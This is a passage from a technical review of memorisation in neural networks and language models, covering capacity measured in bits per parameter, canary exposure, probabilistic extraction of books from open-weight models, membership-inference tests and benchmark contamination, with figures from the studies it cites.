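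The rest of the target's information about the passage counts as generalisation. If the passage would take 550 bits with no model, the target in the first example saves 510 bits. The reference also saves 450 of these, so those 450 reflect general knowledge of the language. The other 60 are unintended memorisation.

This measure detects changes that counterfactual memorisation misses. If training on a document raises the probability of the correct token from 0.6 to 0.99, the token's code length falls by 0.72 bits, but the model's accuracy on it doesn't change because the token was already the top prediction.

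### Filling a model with random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues removed generalisation by training models on tokens drawn uniformly at random. In such data, no string helps to predict another, and the uniform distribution is a perfect reference. If a model encodes a string in fewer bits than the reference does, it must have stored information about that string during training.

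Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, who repeated the experiment, used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on a set of random strings for a long time. Morris and colleagues used a million training steps.
2. Subtract each string's code length under the trained model from 704 bits, counting negative results as zero, and add up the savings.
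3. Repeat with larger sets of strings until the total stops rising.
4. Divide the largest total by the number of parameters.

A model with one million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 million bits can completely store 1,000 strings of 704 bits each. It reaches its capacity at about 5,100 strings. Given 20,000 strings, it stores about 3.6 million bits in total, an average of 180 bits per string.

Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, the type behind most chatbots. The average was 3.51 bits when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the space for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%, so training uses little of the extra space to store data. These figures come from ordinary training, and a better training method might fit more into the same parameters.

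At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity is about one bit for every 520 tokens. Even compressed to three bits per token, the training text would take up about 5.6 terabytes, more than 1,500 times the model's capacity.

A model therefore can't store most of such a training set, but this average is a poor guide to any particular document. At three bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes can hold 9.6 billion tokens, or about 100,000 books of 96,000 tokens each. In practice, a model also has to use some of its parameters for grammar and other general knowledge.

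### Real text and double descent

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text. Unintended memorisation grew with the size of the training set until it reached roughly the capacity measured with random strings. Beyond that point it fell as the models relied more on patterns shared by many passages.

The same experiments produced double descent, in which held-out loss falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model or the training set grows. Here, the second fall began when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity.

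Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can lower its training loss by storing individual passages, but that a full model can lower it further only by using information that applies to many passages, which also helps on new text. The position of the peak is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it by itself.

The 2025 paper called the change "grokking", which usually means a network's sudden improvement on held-out data long after it has fitted its training set. In these experiments, the change comes from adding data rather than from training longer. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word.

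The fall in measured memorisation on large training sets is also partly due to the measure itself. When the reference is a larger, more capable model, a small target model can encode a few stored passages in fewer bits than the reference, but not a large body of text. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits under the reference. The target needs 130 bits if it has not trained on the passage and 105 if it has. Training saved 25 bits, but the formula gives zero because the reference still needs fewer bits than the target. The total for a large training set can therefore fall to zero while the target still holds information about individual passages.

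### Predicting membership inference from size

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to determine whether it trained on a given example. This should become harder as a fixed capacity is spread over more examples. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to the F1 score of a simple test based on the model's loss. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that were in the training set with the share of training examples that were flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 when half the examples are from the training set.

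They describe the law in terms of the ratio between capacity and dataset size. In a form that reproduces their predictions, it is

$$F_1=\tfrac12\Big[1+1.34\,\sigma\big(-33.14\,(n/P-0.034)\big)\Big],\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where n is the number of 64-token training sequences and P the number of parameters. The score is about 1 when there are very few sequences per parameter and falls along an S-shaped curve to 0.5.

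To test the law, they chose training sets for two larger models so that the predicted scores would be 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
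| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions were good at both ends of the curve and worst in the middle, where it is steepest. Under this law, the score falls to 0.55 at seven tokens per parameter. Modern language models usually train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter example trained on 1,875. The predicted score for such models is indistinguishable from 0.5, so the loss-based test should fail on an average training passage.

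Experiments on a real training run support this prediction but show how narrow it is. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that had already trained on 4 trillion. They inserted thousands of documents and held out similar ones. As the reference, they used the released model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

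The new model's loss alone ranked a document that had been inserted once above a similar held-out document only 51.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Banaei and colleagues subtracted the reference model's loss, this rose to 76.7%, so the model had retained information that the simple test could not detect. On average, one exposure lowered the code length by 0.032 bits per token, or about 130 bits for a document of 4,096 tokens. The effect varied so much between documents that even the better test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

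In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) also did better than chance where the law predicts failure. They trained models of 10 million to one billion parameters for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, and compared each with 128 reference models. Their test ranked a training example above an unseen one between 55% and 70% of the time.

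Hayes and colleagues also found that, with a 140-million-parameter model, success was highest at about a million training examples and lower for much smaller and much larger sets, rather than falling steadily as the set grew. Repetition may explain why this result differs from the law. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so their models saw each example more often when the set was small. Hayes and colleagues' models saw each example once. Some of the effect that the law attributes to dataset size may therefore come from repetition.

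### Why other capacity figures differ

Several groups have measured capacity with other kinds of data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies, and Basareh and colleagues used random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. Tan and colleagues kept the random strings but mostly trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to customise a model while its original parameters stay frozen.

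| Study | What the model stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Whole model, 16-bit | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Whole model, 32-bit | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | Whole model, already pretrained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | LoRA adapter only | 2.03 to 3.40 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | About 2 |
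| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures per fact | About 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 exposures per fact | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Part of the difference lies in what each group counts. In the biographies, a birth date has 67,200 possible values and so carries 16 bits, while a university chosen from 300 carries about eight. The independent facts about one person, besides the name, total about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li count only these facts, but the model also has to learn the sentences that express them, often in many wordings. Their figure covers knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, whereas Morris and colleagues count any reduction in the bits needed to encode the exact string.

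Morris and colleagues took the largest total of bits a model stored, regardless of how many strings it had stored only in part. Basareh and colleagues were stricter and looked for the smallest model that got every fact right, so a model that stored 95% of a larger set of facts would have failed.

Training time matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure halved when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Tan and colleagues' readings after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000, and even then they were still creeping up. (With much the same method, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, obtained only about 0.785 bits per parameter for small networks trained on random labels.)

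The adapter results show that how much a parameter stores depends on where it is attached. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, those attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 51% more than those attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The frozen model can also limit storage. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because that model's output layer could not express confident predictions. Adding a single trainable number to scale the output raised this to 3.23 bits per parameter.

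Basareh and colleagues argue that poor tuning and short training led earlier studies to underestimate how capacity grows with model size. In their experiments, the width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This comparison leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for every token and made up 99% of the parameters in their largest experiment. When they counted all parameters, capacity levelled off at about two bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust capacity estimates from lightly tuned models, but not evidence that whole models hold far more than two bits of facts per parameter.

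Other training data can also reduce how much useful information a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts uninformative text, the models stored a twentieth as many biographical facts at 100 exposures as they did without that text. When each biography began with a special token, they stored half as many.

Capacity is only an upper limit on how much a model memorises. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, and it stored about 193 bits specific to those problems. At two bits per parameter, it could have stored more than four million bits.

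### Reference models, code lengths and scale

The random-string experiment has an exact reference, but real text does not, and the choice of reference can raise or lower the measured memorisation. For their text experiments, Morris and colleagues used a reference model whose training data included all of the target's. If the reference has stored part of a passage, the subtraction leaves that part out of the target's measured memorisation. Training the reference on much more text limits this problem, because the reference then has less capacity for each passage.

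A reference model that lacks relevant general knowledge leads to an overestimate of memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes that a text's higher likelihood under the target model can reflect reusable structure as well as exposure to that text. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted documents included many scientific papers, and the new model also became better at predicting similar papers that it had never seen. Its predictions of these unseen papers improved on the reference model's by 0.061 bits per token, and training on a particular paper added a further 0.033. Simple subtraction would have counted both gains as memorisation, although nearly two thirds of the total did not come from training on that paper.

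Counting negative results as zero also biases the total upward. Suppose the target does three bits better than the reference on one unseen passage and three bits worse on another. The measured values are three and zero, so the total is three bits even though the model trained on neither. Tan and colleagues checked for this with unseen random strings, which scored below 0.25 bits each. Measurements on real text need the same check on held-out passages, especially when the memorisation per passage is small.

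Code length also only approximates the length of the shortest description. A short program can print the first 1,000 digits of pi, but a language model that treats them as random needs about 3,300 bits to encode them. If the target model has memorised the digits and the reference model has not, the formula gives thousands of bits of memorisation for a text with a very short description.

Comparing code lengths under the target model and a reference model can also underestimate memorisation. Suppose the target encodes the first half of a 64-token passage in 30 fewer bits than the reference, and the second half in 30 more. The total code lengths are equal, so the measured memorisation is zero. But a code that used the target for the first half and the reference for the second would need only about six bits to record where to switch, so it would be about 24 bits shorter than the reference's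 code. The comparison can also miss content that a model holds in a form that doesn't make the passage's exact wording more likely, such as a translation.

Applying these results to the largest models requires a long extrapolation. The random-string models had at most about 20 million parameters, so the figure of 3.6 gigabytes depends on the same ratio holding for a model 400 times as large. The membership law has been tested on larger models, with up to 1.56 billion parameters.

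Some indirect evidence suggests that models keep storing more as they get larger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions ranging from common knowledge to obscure details. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This suggests that improvements in training have not removed the need for parameters to store facts. But Li measured the share of questions answered correctly, not the number of bits stored, and the relationship predicts a model's size only to within a factor of about three. The results are compatible with a constant capacity per parameter, but they can't show whether it is two bits, 3.6 or some other number.

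## Output and membership tests, and what each can miss

A total in bits does not show which examples a model has memorised. To find out, researchers usually check whether the model can output particular examples, or whether its behaviour reveals that it trained on them. Each test detects only some kinds of memorisation, and some tests give positive results even when a model has memorised nothing.

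### Ranking a planted string

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues turned their experiment with planted digits into a measure called exposure. A researcher picks a string at random from a set R of alternatives, such as all nine-digit numbers, and adds it to the training data. After training, the researcher ranks all the alternatives by the probability that the model gives them. If the planted string has rank r, then

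$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2 r$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so log₂|R| is about 29.9. In one run the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. Since log₂ 1 is zero, its exposure was 29.9 bits, the highest possible. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about a fifteenth as likely. If the planted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits.

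If the model has learned nothing about the planted string, every rank is equally likely, and the exposure reaches k bits with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. An exposure of ten or more occurs by chance about once in a thousand tries, so high exposure is about as strong evidence of memorisation as any test provides. The test also needs no reference model, because the strings the researcher did not plant serve as the comparison.

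Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues usually estimated the rank from a random sample. When the planted string was more likely than every string in the sample, they fitted a curve to the sampled values and extrapolated.

A planted string can rank first even if the model doesn't normally output it. In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019), the model did not produce the planted number after the words "the random number is", but it completed the number correctly once it had the first four digits. The most likely first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. The probability of a first digit is the sum over all the numbers that begin with it, so many unlikely numbers that begin with 0 can together outweigh one likely number that begins with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure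 on fine-tuned language models partly because the ranking can reveal a slight preference for a planted code even when none of the model's responses contain it.

Exposure values depend on the set of alternatives against which a string is ranked. A nine-digit number with an exposure of about 30 ranks first among all possible nine-digit numbers, but a string of eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735 with the same exposure would rank behind about 2¹¹⁴ others.

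Low exposure is weaker evidence, because it applies only to strings like the planted ones. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by planting short phrases of random words in its training data. The phrases planted least often had negligible exposure. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only ten, which placed it in the top 0.1% of alternatives but far from first. These results suggest that the model had not memorised rare, random phrases, but it could still have memorised a real sentence that was easier to learn.

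### Extraction rates

Measuring exposure requires control over the training data. With a finished model, researchers can instead give the model the beginning of a passage they know was in the training data and check whether it produces the rest. The extraction rate is the share of passages for which it does.

The usual version uses greedy output, in which the model always adds its most likely next token. Each passage then either succeeds or fails. But many systems choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same beginning can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction measures the probability p that the model produces the true ending exactly. For an ending of 50 tokens,

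$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr(\text{token }t\mid\text{the beginning and the true tokens before }t)$$

Let p be the probability that the model generates a passage's true ending in one try. A program can calculate p by running the model once over the true passage, without generating any text. The chance of seeing the ending at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Greedy output can miss a passage that the model often produces under random sampling. Suppose the model gives 49 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.4, with a different token at 0.6. Greedy output always gets that token wrong. But a random sample reproduces the whole passage with probability 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 24%, so ten samples have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. Greedy output can also reproduce a passage that random sampling would almost never produce, as when every correct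 token is the model's top choice but has a probability of only 0.5.

A successful extraction doesn't always show that the model memorised the passage tested. A model can complete a list of the months even if that particular list wasn't in its training data. It may also have learned a famous quotation from thousands of web pages rather than from the book the researchers are testing. The evidence is therefore strongest when the model reproduces a long, distinctive ending, and researchers need to check how often the test succeeds on text that wasn't in the training data.

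### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied probabilistic extraction to whole books. Copyright disputes concern specific works, and an average extraction rate is weak evidence about any one of them. The researchers tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They chose 100 at random. The other 100 included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

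They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated p for the 50-token ending. *The Great Gatsby* provided about 27,000 such passages. They counted an extraction as successful if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. At that threshold, the model needs about 2,300 tries to have a 90% chance of producing the ending. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted ending.

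For most books, most models had little or no coverage, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, yet the test extracted nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* from it, piece by piece. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

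| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

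Larger models usually memorised more, but size doesn't explain all the variation. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, although the three are similar in size. Within the Llama family, newer models typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of about the same size.

Extracting a book in pieces involves giving the model 50 tokens of the real text before each passage it has to complete, so success doesn't show that the model can produce the book as continuous text. Cooper and colleagues tested continuous generation separately on Harry Potter. Starting from only the book's opening words, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They describe this as an extreme case.

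They also ran the test on text that the models could not have memorised. Llama models had essentially no coverage of four books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. For one of these novels, no other passage had a probability above about one in 10¹⁵, far below the success threshold of one in 1,000. Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, yielded only four short stretches of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A success in this study is therefore strong evidence that the model memorised the words, but not that it learned them from that book.

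A failure is much less informative, because the result depends on how much text the model receives. Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with beginnings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with beginnings of 800. Coverage of the unseen novel stayed at zero, so the longer beginnings did not simply make the endings easier to guess. Most of *Beloved* was therefore in the model even though the shorter test had missed it. Some passages of other training books were not recovered at any length tested, and the test can't show whether the model lacked them or needed a different prompt.

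### Membership inference and the gap

Membership inference tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training set, and it does not require the model to output any training data. The simplest test classifies an example as a member of the training set if the model predicts it correctly, and as a non-member otherwise.

For the classifier that is right on 98% of its training photographs and 70% of held-out ones, the test correctly labels 98% of the training photographs as members (its true-positive rate) and wrongly labels 70% of the others as members (its false-positive rate). The difference of 28 points, called the membership advantage, equals the generalisation gap. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that this equality holds for any classifier, on average over training sets. Any gap between training and held-out accuracy therefore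 gives some information about membership.

The test is nevertheless poor at identifying members. Given 100 training photographs and 100 others, it labels 168 as members, of which 98 (58%) are, and 32 as non-members, of which 30 (94%) are. The model's answer is therefore good evidence that a photograph was not in the training set when it is wrong, but only weak evidence that the photograph was in the set when it is right.

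A small gap doesn't rule out more successful tests. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with a rigged training procedure. For every training example, it adds extra inputs with arbitrary labels, both computed from the example with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the same inputs for a candidate example and check whether the model returns the expected labels. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary data, so its gap stays about the same, yet someone with the key can identify its training examples almost perfectly. Ordinary training has no such key, but the construction proves that a small gap can't guarantee privacy.

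### The likelihood-ratio test

Some photographs are easy for any model and others are hard, so the same confidence can mean different things. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, take this into account by comparing the target model with models trained with and without each example. Their test has four steps:

1. Train many models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them train on any given example. Carlini and colleagues used 64 models for ImageNet and 256 for their other datasets.
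2. Record each model's probability q for the example's correct label, and convert it to log(q/(1 − q)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Calculate the same value for the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

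A ratio well above one is evidence that the target trained on the example. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1. For an odd photograph, the first might be centred on 6 and the second on 1, so a target value of 5 gives a ratio of about 1,800. For an ordinary photograph, the curves might be centred on 6.2 and 6.0, so the same value gives a ratio of about 0.8, which is slight evidence against membership. A test that used only the target's confidence would treat the two photographs alike.

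Unlike the memorisation score, the likelihood-ratio test gives evidence about one finished model.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge a membership test. Suppose one test identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy. They therefore report how many members a test finds when it wrongly flags only a tiny share of non-members. The table compares their test with a simple one that flags examples with a low loss. Average accuracy in the table is measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

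| Dataset | Test | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low loss | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | Low loss | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | Likelihood ratio | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the low-loss test does better than chance on average but cannot confidently identify any members. The size of the gap between training and held-out performance can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had smaller gaps than their ImageNet models, but a membership test identified more of the CIFAR-10 models' training examples at very low false-positive rates.

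When members are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a low false-positive rate. At the CIFAR-100 rates in the table, a flag is almost always right if half the candidates are members, but about four flags in five are wrong if only one candidate in 1,000 is a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the precision of the likelihood-ratio test dropped substantially for well-regularised models when members were rare and the thresholds came from the comparison models. The scores still ranked examples usefully, but the most confident cases changed between runs. The paper therefore recommends using the test to rank examples by risk, rather than relying on one run to identify a few members.

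### Membership tests on large language models

Membership tests on language models often perform close to chance, either because the models retain little about most documents or because the tests are weak. Hayes and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio test, one of the strongest available, and still did only modestly better than chance. Using 256 comparison models instead of 128 improved the test's ranking of members above non-members by only 0.2%, so having too few comparison models doesn't explain the limited success.

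Results for single documents were also unstable. The probability of correctly flagging a given training document varied across random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. For many documents the average probability was near 0.5, so another training run could easily reverse the result.

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. None of the 713 could practically be extracted from its first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest, the model had only about a one in 100,000 chance of producing the ending on each try, so it would take about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Membership inference can therefore detect traces that are far too weak for extraction.

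Conversely, the likelihood-ratio test, like counterfactual memorisation, may show no difference for a text with many near-duplicates, even if the target can recite it.

The test that Banaei and colleagues ran on OLMo, with a nearly identical model as the reference, would also produce mostly false alarms if members were rare. If members made up 0.2% of the candidates, more than 99% of the documents flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would be non-members.

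Some kinds of text were easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they detected 52.0% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. The percentages are rough because the thresholds were set using few non-members, but they show again that a low average can hide a group of exposed examples.

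Combining documents makes the evidence much stronger. With 13 pairs, each an inserted document and a similar held-out one, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on the collection about 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was an independently trained model with the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier checkpoint of the target.

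This works only if the held-out documents closely match the inserted ones. Otherwise the test also measures the model's general improvement on similar documents, and adding more documents doesn't remove that bias. Many earlier studies had a related flaw, because they used text from before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members. A test could then succeed by recognising newer topics or a different style. Banaei and colleagues cite research in which classifiers that never used the language model beat the best published membership tests on such data.

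### Fresh questions for models with unknown training data

For many commercial models, outsiders don't know the training data and can't train comparison models. They can still compare a model's score on public test questions, which may have been in its training data, with its score on newly written questions of the same kind. The difference is an estimate of the generalisation gap for the public questions.

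*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers.

The comparison is only informative if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Other people picked out the one new problem among five 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

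Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a drop in almost every version. Models that gave the GSM8k problems a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. But a model trained on many imitations of GSM8k could probably show both effects without having seen the test questions. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can only recite answers.

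The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop on the new problems. Their training data may still have included GSM8k, because a model that can solve a problem unaided gains nothing from having memorised the answer. Zhang and colleagues think the models' ability explains the result better than especially careful data filtering does. They doubt that Mistral filtered the data only for Mistral Large, the one model in its family without a drop. The comparison also becomes less sensitive as models improve. If a model solves 95% of the new problems, memorising every public answer could raise its score by at most five points.

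## How training comes to store individual examples

Extraction and membership tests show that trained models retain traces of individual examples. These traces come from the same training updates that teach a network general patterns. The updates continue after the network has learned those patterns.

### Shared patterns first, single examples later

At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every example in the batch, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that example. The program then updates the parameters using the average of these gradients. Suppose a batch contains 100 photographs, and each photograph's gradient would change two parameters by one unit each. All 100 gradients would raise the first parameter, so the average change is one unit. Some would raise the second parameter and others would lower it, at random, so most of the changes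 cancel and the average is typically about 0.1 units. The network therefore first learns what many examples have in common.

Once the network has learned a pattern, examples that fit it contribute almost nothing to further training. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right label. An ordinary photograph with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while an atypical one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 0.95, as much as 95 ordinary photographs. Most of the remaining gradient therefore comes from atypical examples, and parameters that respond to the peculiar details of one photograph can change with little counteracting gradient from the others. The photograph returns in every epoch, and the small updates add up until the network gives it the right label, at which point the parameters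 hold information about that particular photograph.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, describe this shift with a small model. Let A be the part of the remaining loss that the network can reduce through shared features, and B the part that it can reduce only through features of one or a few examples. If both shrink at fixed rates, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\kappa_u A,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-\kappa_v B,\qquad \lambda=\frac{B}{A+B}$$

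and the private share λ rises whenever κ_u is larger than κ_v. Suppose A starts at 90 and halves every epoch, while B starts at 10 and halves every ten epochs. After five epochs, A is 2.8 and B is 7.1, so the private share has gone from 10% to 72% although B itself has fallen. The model assumes that the shared part shrinks faster. The cancelling of pushes makes this plausible, but the support has to come from experiments.

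Li and colleagues built artificial examples from features shared by a whole class, features shared by smaller groups, and a feature unique to each example. The final gap between training and validation accuracy was 18.5 points when the unique feature made up 30% of the total weight, 33.1 points at 50%, and 52.7 points at 70%. Training accuracy was close to 100% in all three cases.

They then copied networks at several stages of training and ran the copies for 150 more steps with altered updates, in which every example in a batch changed each parameter with the same strength but in its own direction. At the start of training, the altered updates changed the gap by only half a point. When training accuracy had reached 75%, 87.5% or 93.75%, they shrank the gap by 7.3, 11.8 and 4.9 points respectively (medians over 12 settings). In repeated runs from the 75% stage, training accuracy fell by 5.4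 points and validation accuracy by only 1.0, so the altered updates had mostly removed late fitting that was of little use on new data.

The evidence from ordinary data is weaker. In 90 fine-tuning runs with three language models, the gradients of different training examples fell on increasingly different parameters as the gap between training and held-out performance grew. This is a correlation, and all three models had already been trained on other data.

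### The evidence since 2017

The idea that networks learn patterns before exceptions predates this account of the mechanism. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) followed up Zhang and colleagues' random-label result by comparing how networks fit real data and noise. They trained 100 networks for one epoch from different starting parameters. Nearly all the networks got certain real images right and certain others wrong, whereas noise images differed in how often they were classified correctly by no more than chance would produce.

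Arpit and colleagues also randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in a training set. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises later work by Liu and colleagues that tracked the mislabelled examples. Early in training, the networks predicted the true label for many of these examples, because correctly labelled examples dominated the gradient. The networks later switched to the wrong labels in the training set. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly links outliers, rare examples and wrong labels to gradients that oppose the overall direction of training.

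Language models also begin by learning simple regularities. Studies reviewed by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position* found that a model's predictions first reflect how common each word is, then which word tends to follow another, then three-word sequences.

A text seems to be easier to store when it contains details that occur in no other text. When Tirumala and colleagues put a unique document number in front of every training text, a model with 125 million parameters fitted the texts faster. Enlarging the vocabulary to hold the numbers explained only part of the gain. In ordinary text, models fitted nouns and numerals before verbs and adjectives, and Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers serve as natural identifiers.

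### Random labels, random pixels and the lookup table

Attri and Guth provide evidence against the simplest picture of memorisation, a lookup table with a separate entry for each example. The evidence comes from their random-label networks, which agreed on the training images but not on new ones, and from 20 more networks trained on random pixels instead of images.

With random pixels, the networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as if each had picked a label at random with the same confidence. Gu and Tresp (2019) had earlier summed up the contrast between true and random labels as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize" in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*.

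Because the networks disagree, they cannot all be labelling a new image by looking up the closest training image under the same measure of closeness. Each network could still be using its own measure, which would depend on its starting parameters.

Attri and Guth then trained networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 images. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, and the width needed to fit random pixels grew as the number of images to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling a set of randomly labelled images therefore required a network about 1.3 times as wide, with about 1.7 times as many parameters. So far this is consistent with storing the images in a table, which also needs more room for more entries.

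Training time does not fit the table. If the network stored each example separately, the number of times it had to process an example would not depend on how many others there were. In fact the number fell as the training set grew. The epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

where n is the number of images. With a fixed batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 presentations per image with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000.

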